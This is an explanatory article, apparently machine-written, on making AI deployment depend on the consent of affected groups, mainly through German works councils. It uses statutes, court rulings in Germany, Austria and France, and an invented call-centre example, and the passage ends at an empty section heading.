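# Requiring the consent of affected groups before an AI system is deployed

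## What a consent gate is and where the practice comes from

A consent gate is a rule that an organisation may not put an AI system into use until the people the system affects, or their representatives, have agreed. The affected group includes everyone whose work, rights or interests the system changes, whether or not they use it. The duty to seek consent usually falls on the deployer, the organisation that puts the system into use, which may not be the company that developed the underlying model.

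The longest-running large example is in Germany, where employers have needed a works council's agreement since 1972 before introducing much of the technology that can monitor staff. A workplace's employees elect the council, which has rights set by law and is separate from any trade union. The rule now routinely applies to AI tools, though it was not written with them in mind.

### Four strengths of right

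Employees can have more or less power over a decision that concerns them. An information right entitles them to learn about a system but gives them no power over it. Consultation also gives them a hearing before the decision, but management may still decide alone. Under co-determination, management needs the agreement of the employees' representatives or a third party's ruling in place of that agreement. Under an absolute veto, the system cannot be deployed if the group refuses, and no third party can override the refusal. Only co-determination and the absolute veto are consent gates.

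An invented case illustrates the difference. The management of a German call centre with 400 staff wants to buy a general-purpose AI assistant to look up answers, summarise calls and draft follow-up emails. The assistant can also score every call for tone, length and adherence to the script, and rank the agents by their scores. According to *Employee Representation at the Enterprise in Germany*, by the labour lawyer Waas, a workplace with 400 voting employees elects a works council of nine members, at least one of whom is fully released from ordinary duties.

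If the nine had only a right to information, management would hand over the documents and switch on the scoring as planned. Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils this right. Section 80 requires the employer to give the council "comprehensive information" in good time, and section 90 extends the duty to plans for working procedures "including the use of artificial intelligence" (English translation provided by the Federal Ministry of Justice).

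Section 90 also gives the council a right to be consulted early enough for the plans to reflect its suggestions and objections. The council might point out that whoever takes the angriest callers will get unfairly low scores. Management has to listen, but it may still buy the product unchanged.

Co-determination changes the bargaining because management cannot start scoring if the nine say no. Section 87 covers the introduction and use of technical devices "designed to monitor" behaviour or performance, which the courts interpret to include systems merely capable of it. If the nine refuse, either side can go to the conciliation board, a panel with equal numbers from both sides and an independent chair, whose decision replaces an agreement. The board might allow scores for training and forbid them in appraisals. Brenscheidt (2026), in *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany*, a toolkit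 for heads of human resources, calls co-determination "a veto right". That overstates it a little, since the council can delay the system but cannot be sure of keeping it out.

Several of these rights can apply to one product. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) sorts the German rules by what a system does. The co-determination right over guidelines for selecting staff would not normally apply to an assistant that answers questions and drafts text, but it would apply to a tool that filters employees for redundancy. In the call centre, the scoring clearly needs agreement. The email drafting may need it too, depending largely on what the assistant records about the people using it.

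If the nine had an absolute veto, they could stop the scoring by refusing consent. Austria has a rule of this kind. Under section 96 of the Austrian Labour Constitution Act, an employer who uses a monitoring system that affects human dignity without a works agreement breaks the law, according to Eurofound's *Austria* (2023), an entry in a database that the EU's agency for working conditions maintains. For other automated processing of employees' personal data, beyond general details and qualifications, the next section requires only "replaceable consent" (JUSLINE, *§ 96a ArbVG Ersetzbare Zustimmung*). Measures that infringe dignity, rather than only affecting it, are unlawful even if the works council consents, according to Eurofound's *Works councils oppose electronic surveillance*. The same article reports that Austrian employees and councils don't make full use of these rights, often because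 they lack the expertise.

According to *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021), Dutch employers need their employee representatives' approval for most changes to workplace rules, but on major strategic decisions the representatives can only advise and then appeal to a court, which typically overturns only obvious negligence. France requires only consultation, and Brenscheidt lists it among the countries where the employer can ultimately overrule a works council's objection.

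### Why the group consents and not each worker

Management could instead ask each of the 400 agents to sign a consent form, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats such consent as a poor legal basis. The GDPR requires consent to be "freely given", and one of its recitals warns against relying on it where one party clearly has more power. *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), issued by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, says that employees can hardly refuse an employer without fearing, or actually running, a risk of some detriment. Its examples, switching on workplace cameras and filling out assessment forms, are close to the call centre case. The EDPB concludes that employees' consent cannot be the legal basis for most data processing at work.

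They leave a narrow exception for cases where refusal has no adverse consequences at all. For example, when a film crew comes to an office, anyone who doesn't want to be filmed can work at an equivalent desk elsewhere for the day. Agents who decline call scoring can't avoid its effects in this way. If 300 agents accept it and 100 decline, supervisors still judge the 100 against the scores of the 300.

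The EDPB's argument shows only that individual consent is weak. The EDPB points employers towards other legal grounds for processing data and does not propose group consent instead. The case for group consent rests on the protected position of the group's representatives. An employer can dismiss a works council member only on grounds grave enough for dismissal without notice, and even then needs the consent of the council or a court. Anyone who disadvantages a member because of their office risks a fine or up to a year in prison, as Waas notes. The nine members can therefore refuse at far less personal risk than an agent on a temporary contract, and management cannot tell from a single collective refusal which agents were against.

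Group consent also has a drawback for people who disagree with the group. A works agreement, the binding written contract between employer and works council, applies directly to every employee it covers, and employees cannot waive their rights under it unless the council agrees. This prevents management from persuading agents one at a time to give up those rights. But an agent who would accept scoring in return for a bonus may be unable to, and a colleague who objects to all scoring has to live with whatever the council accepted.

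### German works councils up to 1972

Some German factories had workers' committees before any law provided for them. The Workers Protection Act of 1891 gave these committees a legal basis but left them voluntary. Some people opposed them, fearing that they would split the workers' movement and weaken the unions. In 1916 the committees became mandatory in businesses with 50 or more employees.

After the First World War, German unions and employers' associations signed a series of power-sharing agreements that led to the Works Councils Act of 1920. Revolutionary labour groups thought the bill far too conciliatory. Jäger and colleagues describe a bloody demonstration of 100,000 workers in front of the Reichstag while the bill was being passed. The Nazi regime later abolished the councils. An Act of 1934 made the employer "leader of the establishment" and the staff his "followers", which left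 the staff no way to withhold consent.

The Allied powers made works councils possible again after 1945, and the first Works Constitution Act, which included some co-determination rights, followed in 1952. According to German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of sources, employers, labour and politicians all wanted a law that gave workers some participation in companies of all sizes. But labour groups again opposed the Act because they expected it to weaken their movement. The Works Constitution Act of 1972 extended co-determination, and its coverage of monitoring technology matters most for AI. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2025) credits this Act with significantly strengthening the councils. The government, led by the Social Democrats, had first meant to turn works councils into extensions of the unions, but it did not succeed, and union influence over them stayed limited.

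Parliament has since added references to artificial intelligence to several sections of the Act. The monitoring clause still uses the term "technical devices", and Brenscheidt lists it among the "pre-Internet laws" that employers now have to work with.

In return for these powers, works councils have a duty to keep the peace. They may not call a strike against the employer, though their members may join one that a union calls. They must try to settle disputes by negotiation, then go to the conciliation board or a court. For a works council, the right to withhold agreement in effect takes the place of a strike, which helps explain why employers and unions fight over it so hard.

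In German law, "co-determination" also refers to employees having seats on a company's supervisory board. Companies with between 500 and 2,000 employees must give workers a third of the seats. Above 2,000 the share rises to half, but the shareholders hold the tie-breaking vote. Full parity exists only in coal, steel and mining, where Chancellor Konrad Adenauer negotiated a compromise in 1950 and 1951 that preserved it. Employee members deal with the whole company's strategy and gain financial and strategic information, but they usually lack the votes to beat the shareholders and often defer to them, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Codetermination and power in the workplace*. In the call centre, a worker on the board might hear that the company is investing in AI, but the works council can stop the scoring from going live. From here on, "co-determination" means only that power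 of the works council.

### The case for a gate and the rival case

The argument for a consent gate starts from what affected workers know. Call-center agents can tell whether a call runs long because the agent is slow or because the caller is eighty and frightened. A buyer comparing products can't, and a score that treats the two alike will make both the service and the job worse. Economists make the point more generally. One argument for co-determination that Jäger and colleagues collect is that it gives workers a reason to share information that management would otherwise miss.

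If the scoring is wrong, an agent loses a bonus or a job, while the manager who chose the system loses very little. Wolfgang Katzian, president of the Austrian trade union federation, said in a statement from ÖGB (2026) that the people directly affected by these changes must have an active say. IG Metall, Germany's metalworkers' union, similarly argues in Rhein-Zeitung's *IG Metall* (2026) that works councils protect employees' health and rights and deserve more power. Unions have an obvious stake in saying so. Another argument, which does not depend on results, is that people who spend their working lives under an authority are owed some share in it.

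Opponents object first to the delay. In September 2026 the BDA, the confederation of German employers' associations, asked that employers be allowed to make provisional decisions in urgent cases without waiting for the works council or the conciliation board. Its president, Rainer Dulger, warned in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber* of lost orders and delayed digitalisation, and said that works councils were not "co-managers". In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling objected that shared control reduces investment. If workers share control of a firm, they can claim much of the gain from a new investment once the money is spent, and investors who foresee this put in less.

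The objection from expertise is harder to dismiss, because supporters of co-determination partly accept it. Nine call-centre agents have no obvious way to judge whether a scoring model treats regional accents fairly, and their employer may not know either if the vendor keeps the model's workings secret. A regulator with a testing laboratory might do better. Ernesto Klengel, who directs a labour law institute at the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation, writes in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* (2026) that works councils do their best to limit the risks of AI, but he considers standards above the level of the single company indispensable in the medium term. This is a stronger argument for having both regulators and consent gates than for replacing one with the other. A regulator can establish whether a scoring model is accurate across accents, but expertise in machine learning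 does not settle whether this call centre should rank its staff at all.

Germany's governing coalition wants to help employers introduce AI more easily and quickly while respecting co-determination. Covington expects employers' associations and unions to draft proposals that may change the Act. In December 2026, the BDA and the DGB, the German trade union confederation, agreed on a joint position on AI's opportunities for the economy but not on the role of co-determination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026).

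### Three tests

Neither side can win this in the abstract, and a consent gate has to answer to three tests in practice.

One question is whether the need for consent changes systems. The delay is worth having only if it does, so that the scoring is narrower, or never goes live, because nine people had to agree. Works councils are older than the research on this question. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, a research project on German works councils that runs until September 2028, notes that the effect of worker voice on AI adoption "remains largely unstudied".

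The gate can fail in opposite ways. The nine may sign an agreement they do not understand, giving a harmful system legitimacy it would otherwise lack. Or they may hold up a harmless drafting tool for months, perhaps to win a concession on something unrelated. A reform that reduces one error can easily increase the other.

The last test is whether the gate scales. The call centre has a list of voters, an elected works council and access to a labour court. Even in Germany, that is no longer usual. The employer-linked German Economic Institute found that works councils now represent only one in three private-sector employees, down from one in two in 1996. Residents under a city's cameras seldom have an elected body with comparable rights over technology, and the people affected by a general-purpose model have no common electorate.

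## Deciding which systems need consent

Someone must first decide whether a system needs a works council's consent. That depends on the trigger, the condition in the law that makes consent mandatory.

In Germany, the main trigger for consent is the monitoring clause, section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act. The official translation uses "designed to monitor", but the German phrase, *dazu bestimmt*, is closer to "intended to". On a literal reading, an employer who bought a system for another purpose could say it was never intended for monitoring and deploy it without the works council's consent.

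### From "intended" to "capable"

Since 1975, Germany's Federal Labour Court, the Bundesarbeitsgericht, has treated a device as intended for monitoring if it is objectively capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intended. *Eckpunkte für eine Betriebsvereinbarung über die Einführung und Anwendung technischer Einrichtungen*, a set of key points for drafting works agreements, calls this settled case law.

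The court interprets the clause according to its purpose, which is to protect employees' personality rights against surveillance that is disproportionate and that no legitimate interest of the employer justifies. Employees often cannot tell that a machine is collecting data about them, and they usually cannot avoid it. For a long time they also had little other protection. The labour lawyer Middel notes in *Workplace surveillance in the light of employee data protection* that Germany's Data Protection Act of 1977 had no specific rules on employment, and that parliament added one only in 2009, after surveillance incidents at the rail operator Deutsche Bahn. The monitoring clause was by then 37 years old. The lack of other protection probably helps explain why the court interpreted the clause so broadly.

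The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Beschluss vom 16. Juli 2024* (2024), a decision about headsets in a clothes shop, sets out the test in detail. The shop had more than 200 employees and, like the call centre, a works council of nine. The retailer planned to use about 34 headsets, which connected everyone wearing one in a single conversation. The system could not record speech. Staff took a headset at random from a pool each day, and nobody noted who had which.

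The court looked separately at two kinds of information. IT staff in Dublin could see on a web portal when each headset connected to the shop's base station. This did not count as monitoring, because nobody could match a headset to a person. Data about a group count as monitoring only if the pressure on the group reaches each member, as the court had found in an earlier case about six to eight workers paid a shared piecework rate.

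Managers with a headset could, however, listen to everyone's conversations at any time, and they could recognise a speaker by voice, by the subject of the conversation or from the duty roster. An employee who took the headset off or turned the volume to zero would only give the manager reason to suspect that they weren't working. The court concluded that the headsets put staff under constant pressure and needed agreement even though they stored nothing. The nine members still lost their case, because the right to agree belonged to the retailer's central works council.

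So the clause covers a device if it does at least part of the monitoring itself, by automatically collecting, storing or processing information that someone can trace to an individual. That excludes a supervisor who walks round the call centre with a notebook, but includes an AI assistant that logs each agent's questions, even if no manager ever opens the log.

### No minimum threshold

Employers have tried to add a minimum threshold to this test. One employer switched from recording attendance times by hand to using Microsoft Excel, and the works council won in two courts. The employer then sought leave to appeal, asking whether everyday software that merely makes adding up easier should have to meet some threshold of significance before it counts as monitoring.

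In its *Beschluss vom 23. Oktober 2018* (2018), the Bundesarbeitsgericht refused to hear the appeal because it thought the answer obvious. It had ruled in 2012 that SAP's personnel software needs agreement, and a spreadsheet that does the same job needs it too. Once attendance data exist in digital form, an employer can process them in ways that amount to monitoring. Given the purpose of the clause, the requirement applies however trivial or common the program is.

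The clause also covers systems that serve a good purpose. IOE, the international employers' organisation, reports a German case in which a company used camera images to check that staff kept their distance during the Covid-19 pandemic. The company sent the files abroad, where they were anonymised, but the court still found that the company had violated the works council's rights over both monitoring and health.

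Because the clause has no threshold, it covers much ordinary software. Ius Laboris, a network of employment law firms, estimates that 80% of IT applications allow conclusions about their users' performance or behaviour. That is a lawyers' rule of thumb more than a measurement, but a share that large is plausible, since almost any program with a personal login records who did what and when. One advantage of the wide reading is that the two sides don't have to settle whether a product counts as AI, which they could argue about for months.

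### The other German triggers

Other parts of the Act apply to how an employer uses a system. Section 87(1) no. 1 gives the council co-determination over rules of conduct in the workplace. The courts distinguish these from instructions about the work itself, which management may give alone. A ban on private phones at desks would need the council's agreement, but an instruction to check every drafted email before sending it normally would not. No. 7 covers arrangements to protect health where legislation places a duty on the employer but leaves open how to meet it.

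Sections 94 and 95 require the council's approval for general criteria for assessing staff and for guidelines on whom to hire, transfer, regrade or dismiss. Under section 95(2a), the guidelines need approval even when AI helps to draw them up. If pay depends on performance, nos. 10 and 11 of section 87(1) also give the council co-determination over pay principles and bonus rates.

The call scores could trigger most of these provisions. Producing them already counts as monitoring. If supervisors use them in appraisals, management needs agreement on the criteria, and if it pays bonuses by rank, it needs agreement on the rates. If it later selects people for redundancy by score, section 95 applies too. The email drafting may trigger only the monitoring clause. None of the rights in section 87 apply where a statute or a collective agreement has already settled the matter.

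### The Hamburg ruling on ChatGPT

On 16 January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court applied three of these triggers to generative AI (case 24 BVGa 1/24). Fingerle and Schubert (2024) describe the employer as a global manufacturer of medical technology. It allowed staff to use ChatGPT and similar tools for work through a web browser. Use was voluntary, and employees had to open and pay for their own private accounts. The company published intranet guidelines encouraging employees to treat generative AI as a new tool, but it did not know who had an account or what they typed into it.

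In December 2023 the works council demanded that the company block the tools, take the guidelines off the intranet, and ban AI software until the two sides had reached a works agreement on it. When the company did not comply, the council asked the court for a temporary injunction.

The court rejected every ground. The guidelines told employees how to do their work, so they were not rules of conduct under no. 1. Under no. 7, the council alleged mental strain but did not show any specific danger to health. On monitoring, the court accepted that ChatGPT collects data about its users, but the provider held the data and the employer could not access them. The guidelines also required staff to say when they had used AI in their work, but according to the law blog Employment Law Worldview, this did not count as technical monitoring because the information came from the employee, not the device.

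The employer's case was weakest on the browser, because an employer who can read browser history can see who visits ChatGPT and how often. The employer still won because it already had a works agreement on browsers. The law firm Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024) argues that without that agreement, the works council would have had a right to be involved even though the accounts were private.

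Company accounts would very likely have changed the result, because the employer could then look up who used the tool, when and for what. Fingerle and Schubert expect the courts to treat such accounts like Microsoft Office 365, on which the Federal Labour Court ruled in 2022. The same would apply to the call centre if it bought its assistant under a company licence and gave each agent a login. The headset decision, six months after Hamburg, did not involve AI but fits the same pattern, in which live access by a manager triggers the need for consent and data that nobody can tie to a person do not.

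The Hamburg decision is a first-instance ruling in a fast-track procedure, so other courts need not follow it. Employers would be especially unwise to rely on its treatment of AI guidelines. Covington's July 2026 overview still rates co-determination as a high risk for employers when they set clear rules on how staff use AI tools. The Hamburg court added that the council still has its weaker rights under section 90 when an employer plans to use AI.

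### France: when a pilot is already deployment

French judges have had to draw a similar line for a weaker right, the right to be consulted. In French companies with at least 50 employees, management must consult an elected social and economic committee (CSE) before certain decisions. Under Article L.2312-8 of the Labour Code, these include introducing new technologies and making any major change to health, safety or working conditions. A judge can suspend a system that management introduced without consulting the committee, so which systems require consultation matters almost as much as the similar question does in Germany.

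Employers often argue that they are only running a trial. According to Maïté Ollivier, a lawyer writing on Lexplicite, judges' response to this argument comes from a Paris order made on the same day as the Hamburg ruling. A company was testing a platform that had staff enter the time they spent on each task and could compare it with a standard time. Management had already decided to introduce a new system of this kind, so the judge saw the trial as a step in carrying out that decision, not as preparation for it, and held that the company should have consulted first.

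A court in Nanterre applied the same reasoning on 14 February 2025. *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, describes the case. In January 2024 a company told its committee about several new applications that used AI. The committee asked repeatedly for a consultation and went to court in June. Management opened the consultation in September, but by November the committee was back in court, complaining that staff were already using the tools. The company said it was still experimenting, but the judge treated the pilot as a first deployment because all the employees concerned were using the applications at least in part. The judge ordered the company to suspend the tools until the consultation was over and to pay the committee €5,000 in provisional damages.

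Ollivier concludes that a company can probably still test several products on some of its staff to choose one, without consulting. The Nanterre judge seems to have given a lot of weight to how many staff were involved. In France, the call centre would probably be safe to let ten agents compare three assistants for a month without consulting, but not to give one assistant to all 400 and call this a pilot.

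### How much effect is enough

Once a system is past the trial stage, French judges consider how it affects the people who work with it. A trade press publisher in Créteil gave its journalists tools that polished articles, transcribed recordings and wrote articles from the transcripts. On 15 July 2025 the judge held that AI is, beyond serious dispute, a new technology, and that its use in the press was likely to affect working conditions. CMS's *L'IA suspendue* notes that the judge suspended the tools but allowed the company's AI working groups to continue.

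In the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025), the judge treated two disputed systems at the public broadcaster France Télévisions differently. One was Raiponse, a chatbot for questions about human resources. The company had consulted the committee on the first version in 2022, then replaced the underlying technology with a large language model in 2025. The committee feared that a wrong answer would lead staff to give up entitlements. The judge found that no new consultation was required, because the old version had also been right only about 85% of the time and the new one mainly added topics and documents.

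The other system, MedIAGen, was a secure platform through which staff could use the generative AI tools on the market and build their own assistants. About 800 people had used it since 2024, and the company now wanted to open it to everybody. The company argued that use was optional and that the platform only provided a safer way to do what employees were already doing on outside websites. The judge conceded that nobody yet knew the platform's precise impact on staff. But she considered it sufficient that the company had promised greater efficiency through automation in its own documents, that training would spread the platform's use, and that it could affect how everyone worked. She ordered the company to suspend the rollout until it had consulted.

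Grégoire Loiseau, a law professor who advises CMS, objects in CMS's *Intelligence artificielle* that this allows a committee to demand consultation on a mere suspicion of risk. He accepts that a committee need not prove actual harm, but thinks it should have to point to a foreseeable risk. His criticism is fair in this case, because 800 people had used MedIAGen for months, which was long enough to find such a risk. It is less convincing for a system that no one has used yet, because the employer and the vendor hold the best evidence of its likely effects.

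CS Group, a software firm with nearly 2,000 employees in France, was replacing a program in which staff entered their skills and generated CVs with two new ones. The old program already used AI, and the company argued that nothing had really changed. In the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026), the judge found that the functions of the new programs did not go substantially further. But only two business units had used the old program, while everyone would use the new ones, and managers would start drawing on the data in annual reviews. The judge ordered a consultation and suspended the rollout in the meantime. CMS's *Déploiement de l’IA* observes that a strict reading of "new technologies" could have led to the opposite result, and that the effects on staff now matter more than the technical novelty.

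### Why Copilot 365 needed no consultation

Less than two weeks later, on 10 February 2026, a Paris judge reached the opposite conclusion, finding that a company did not have to consult its committee about Copilot 365, the Microsoft office assistant it had offered its staff. The committee had appointed an expert to examine the assistant, which presupposes a consultation. According to CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important*, the order rests on two grounds, either of which would have been enough. First, the company was running a four-month trial with volunteers and had not yet decided on a rollout. Second, the committee's fears, such as deskilling, lost posts and more intense work, were hypothetical because the assistant was not tied to any specific task or post. The judge added that higher productivity is not in itself a risk to health.

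The timing partly explains why this order differed from the others. Four months with volunteers before any decision is much closer to a real test than the Nanterre pilot, which involved everyone concerned. The voluntary basis cannot explain the difference, because MedIAGen was optional too. The legal argument also differed. The committee had relied on the part of Article L.2312-8 about major changes to health, safety or working conditions, and not on the part about new technologies. The judge in the France Télévisions case had said that a project need not be major for the part about new technologies to apply.

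CMS thinks the committee would have lost on the other ground as well, because any consultation requires an identifiable effect on staff. That view is hard to reconcile with the MedIAGen order, where potential effects were enough. The Copilot 365 decision therefore gives employers little protection once a trial ends and the rollout begins. All of these French decisions are also interim orders by judges of first instance, and other judges may rule differently.

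### Three ways to draw the line

A legislator could base the trigger on what a system is technically able to do, as in the German monitoring clause, or on how it affects people, as French judges increasingly do. Austria's rule on monitoring that affects human dignity is also based on effects. A third option is to list high-risk uses, as the EU's AI Act does. Its list includes software for evaluating employees, although Covington points out that this gives the works council only a right to information. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work takes a similar approach, and Loiseau notes that it requires consultation on automated systems for monitoring and decision-making.

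The designs produce different results when applied to the call centre. Suppose that management also plans a chatbot to answer half of the customers' questions without an agent. For comparison, the table includes an attendance spreadsheet like the one in the 2018 case. The table assumes that each trigger leads to a full consent requirement, which is not the law in France or under the AI Act.

| System in the call centre | Capable of monitoring | Effect on people | List of high-risk uses |
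|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring and ranking of calls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Email drafting with company logins | Yes, if logs identify agents | Probably, after the trial stage | No |
| Email drafting with private accounts | No, if the employer sees no data | Disputable | No |
| Chatbot that takes over half the questions | No, if it records nothing about agents | Yes | Usually no |
| Attendance spreadsheet | Yes | Usually no | No |

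The capability test is the easiest to apply before a system goes live. The works council can ask what the software logs and who can see the logs, and the vendor should know. The drawback is that management needs agreement even for a spreadsheet, which hardly changes anyone's working day. Employers can also avoid the requirement by giving up oversight. The Hamburg company avoided co-determination by leaving its staff to use their private accounts, where it could neither see nor secure what they typed. France Télévisions set up MedIAGen to keep such data safe. Under the German test, a company that did the same and gave each user a login would probably need agreement, even though it took more care with the data than the Hamburg company, which needed none.

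A trigger based on effects best fits the purpose of a consent gate, and it would exempt the spreadsheet, but it requires a forecast. In the call centre, management would say that drafting saves agents some typing. The works council would reply that management will soon expect twice as many emails an hour, and nobody could prove either claim in advance. The process can also become circular. In the Copilot case, the committee wanted an expert to find out how the tool would affect people's work, and it lost the expert partly because it could not already say. If the law uses this kind of trigger, it should require the deployer to explain the likely effects, because the deployer chose the system and knows what it is supposed to save.

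Lists are predictable, and they concentrate effort on uses that most people would agree are serious. They can also prohibit a use even if the affected group consents to it. As Ollivier mentions, the AI Act bans AI that recognises emotions at work in most circumstances. The call centre's tone scores could fall under that ban if the software infers how agents feel from their voices, and the works council's consent would not then make them lawful.

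A general-purpose assistant is hard to classify using a list, however, because it has no fixed use. The call centre could install it for drafting, which is not on the list, and turn on the scoring a year later. Management would then need consent for the scoring, but the requirement could be enforced only if someone noticed the change. A list also does not account for scale. Scoring ten volunteers' calls for their own training counts as evaluation, as does ranking all 400 agents.

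German law already mixes the three triggers, since section 95 works like a short list of uses and the health clause depends on effects. The mixture makes sense, but the broadest trigger, the capability to monitor, is also the one least connected to how much is at stake. It would be better to require agreement for a short list of uses, such as scoring, ranking and selection, and to add an effects test for whatever the list misses. For systems that are merely capable of monitoring, the employer could then have to inform and consult the works council, and would need its agreement only to use the data. The drawback, which the Federal Labour Court saw in the Excel case, is that once the data exist, the works council has to trust that nobody will look at them.

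### Job loss, errors and customers

Whether a system monitors workers is a poor guide to whether it harms them in other ways. The chatbot in the table could eliminate the jobs of 150 agents without recording anything about them, so the monitoring clause would not apply. German law covers job loss separately, under the rules on major operational changes in sections 111 and 112. Covington explains that the employer must inform the works council and negotiate over whether and how to make the change, but the council cannot force a deal on that point. It can enforce only a social plan, which compensates employees for the disadvantages, although it can hold up the use of a spreadsheet that records attendance times.

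A works council may use its consent to the logs as leverage in talks about jobs, but that leverage depends on the vendor's settings. If the vendor removes the agents' names from the logs, as the retailer's pool of shared headsets effectively did, the system protects privacy better, but the council loses leverage over jobs, which are a separate issue from privacy.

To find out why customers received wrong information, the call centre needs a record of what the assistant drafted, what the agent changed and who sent the email. But that record is what makes the system capable of monitoring agents. An assistant that doesn't keep one is easier to introduce and harder to correct. The best solution is an agreement that allows the logs to be used for tracing errors but not for appraisals, though an employer in a hurry may prefer to have no logs.

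The test does not cover customers. If the assistant gives a customer a made-up cancellation deadline and she pays for another year as a result, the monitoring clause does not apply to her loss. The agents may well have foreseen the mistake, but their works council has only a right to be consulted about such errors.

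## Who speaks for the affected, and what they need to know

A consent requirement has no effect in a workplace where nobody can give or refuse consent. If the call centre had no works council, management could introduce call scoring on its own, even if the monitoring clause clearly covers the software. The agents would keep their individual rights under data protection law, but nobody could make management negotiate.

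### How many workplaces have a works council

Most German workplaces are in that position. In 2024, 7% of private workplaces with at least five employees had a works council, down from 12% in 1996. Large workplaces are far more likely to have one, so these councils represented 37% of employees in 2024. The figures come from *Tarifbindung und betriebliche Interessenvertretung* (Hohendanner and Kohaut, 2025), which uses the IAB Establishment Panel, a yearly survey by the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. The figures predate the regular council elections of spring 2026.

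The breakdown by size includes the public sector, where staff councils do a similar job.

| Employees in the workplace | Workplaces with a council, 2024 |
|---|---|
| 5 to 9 | 2% |
| 10 to 20 | 6% |
| 21 to 50 | 15% |
| 51 to 100 | 32% |
| 101 to 200 | 49% |
| More than 200 | 74% |

A call centre with 400 staff therefore probably has a council. Forty independent shops with ten staff each employ as many people, but probably only two or three of the shops have one. Coverage also varies by sector, with 69% of employees in finance and insurance working somewhere with a council, compared with 16% in retail and 8% in hotels and restaurants. Coverage does not match need, since shop assistants and waiters can be monitored as closely as bank clerks.

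Employees may elect a works council once a workplace has five permanent staff, but no authority makes them do it. A workplace has no council unless its staff or a union starts an election, and some employers obstruct elections. The Act also exempts religious communities and their charities. The two big church welfare organisations, Diakonie and Caritas, alone employ more than 1.3 million people. Some workplaces have round tables or staff spokespeople instead, but Hohendanner and Kohaut point out that these lack a works council's co-determination rights and tend to be much less stable.

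If staff at an employer without a council elect one later, it can claim co-determination over monitoring systems that are already running, as Covington notes. An employer that introduced call scoring on its own in 2025 could have to negotiate over it in 2027.

### Couriers managed by an app

Food couriers in cities such as Braunschweig, Kiel and Bremen elected their own works councils and then had to defend the councils' existence in court, according to heise online's *Federal Labor Court*. Their employers objected that a delivery area is not the kind of unit that can have a works council.

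The Act ties each council to an establishment, which the courts define as a unit where a single management directs the staff towards a common purpose. Part of an establishment can have its own council if it has some management of its own and is either far from the main site or independent in its tasks and organisation. This definition is a poor fit for couriers who get their shifts and orders from a phone.

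Judges disagreed at first. The couriers in Aachen had elected a council in May 2023, and in April 2024 the local labour court held that they were entitled to because their delivery area was clearly bounded (the Arbeitsgericht Aachen's *Mittels App eingesetzte Auslieferungsfahrer in einem abgrenzbaren Liefergebiet können einen eigenständigen Betriebsrat* (2024)). The regional labour courts of Schleswig-Holstein (August 2024), Hamburg (November 2024) and Cologne (7 March 2025) then took the opposite view. According to Simmons & Simmons' *No works council election for app/AI organisations* (2025), the Cologne judges held that instructions from an app do not amount to managerial authority, and those in Schleswig-Holstein added that an employer's use of AI can affect what a council has a say in, but not whether a workplace can elect one.

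The Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) settled the question on 28 January 2026 in *7 ABR 26/24*. The employer was a delivery platform that ran its business from "hub cities" and "remote cities". Coordinators in the hubs took sick notes, granted leave, revised shift plans and decided on warnings and dismissals. The remote cities had only couriers, who dealt with the company mainly through an app or by email. The couriers in one remote city, which the decision calls K, had elected a council in March 2023. Their coordinators worked in another city and were also responsible for the couriers there and in a third city.

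The council in K argued that the old definition no longer suited digital work, and that it should be enough for the couriers in one place to share interests. The judges rejected this because members of a group do not agree on everything and their interests shift, so a unit defined by shared interests would have no stable boundary. A council also needs a counterpart with the power to give instructions, because otherwise it has nobody to exercise its rights against. The judges said they would keep the old definition at least until parliament changed the law.

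The ruling required some management for K alone, but the managers could have been anywhere. News reports overstated this by describing the ruling as requiring managers on site. The couriers still have a vote. Eurofound explains that they now count as part of the central operation or the nearest hub for representation, which keeps co-determination from being split among many small units. The court left open which of the two K belongs to.

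The council in K may still serve its full term. An employee who was not a lawyer signed the company's challenge to the election, and the lower court must now check whether he had proper authority within the two-week deadline. If he did not, the challenge came too late, and the election stands despite its defects.

The court's point about a counterpart is a good one. Nobody in K could have changed the app, so a council there would have been negotiating with people who had no power over it. A council for a larger unit is better placed to negotiate with someone who can change it. But the ruling also lets an employer influence the size of the electorate through its organisation chart. If the company had given K its own coordinator, the couriers there would have had a much stronger case for a separate council. As software takes over more of the coordinators' work, each coordinator can cover more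 cities, and the representatives end up further from the people they speak for.

### People with no vote

Some of the people an AI system affects cannot vote for the works council, and job applicants are the clearest example. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026), a survey of German companies by the publicly funded Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, found that about 11% used AI for a first screening of job applications. The works council has a say over the selection guidelines, but the applicants whom the software rejects will probably never hear of the council.

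The council may still protect applicants, since its members have to work with whoever gets hired. But its voters' interests can conflict with those of outsiders. In the call centre, the nine might accept a crude filter for external applicants if management drops call scoring in return. Both sides would be content with that bargain, which would harm applicants who had no part in negotiating it.

Contractors are in a similar position. A self-employed trainer who works at the call centre twice a week has no vote, even if the assistant records everything she types. Agency workers can vote under section 7 of the Act if they will be at the workplace for more than three months. The employer must also tell the council about people who work there without an employment contract, including their tasks and hours. The council can therefore find out that the system affects contractors, even though they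 can't vote in its next election.

Customers have no representative in this procedure. Neither do people outside the workplace, such as the residents of a city that installs cameras or an Indigenous people whose language recordings a company wants to use. A consent requirement for them would need a different kind of representative.

Giving each group a seat on the works council would be difficult because applicants and customers change from week to week and have no way to choose a delegate. It would be more practical to let the council decide on staff matters and to protect outsiders by other means, such as a regulator, a right to complain or an independent test of the hiring filter. An employer should not present the council's agreement as the consent of everyone the system affects.

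### Which council decides on a company-wide system

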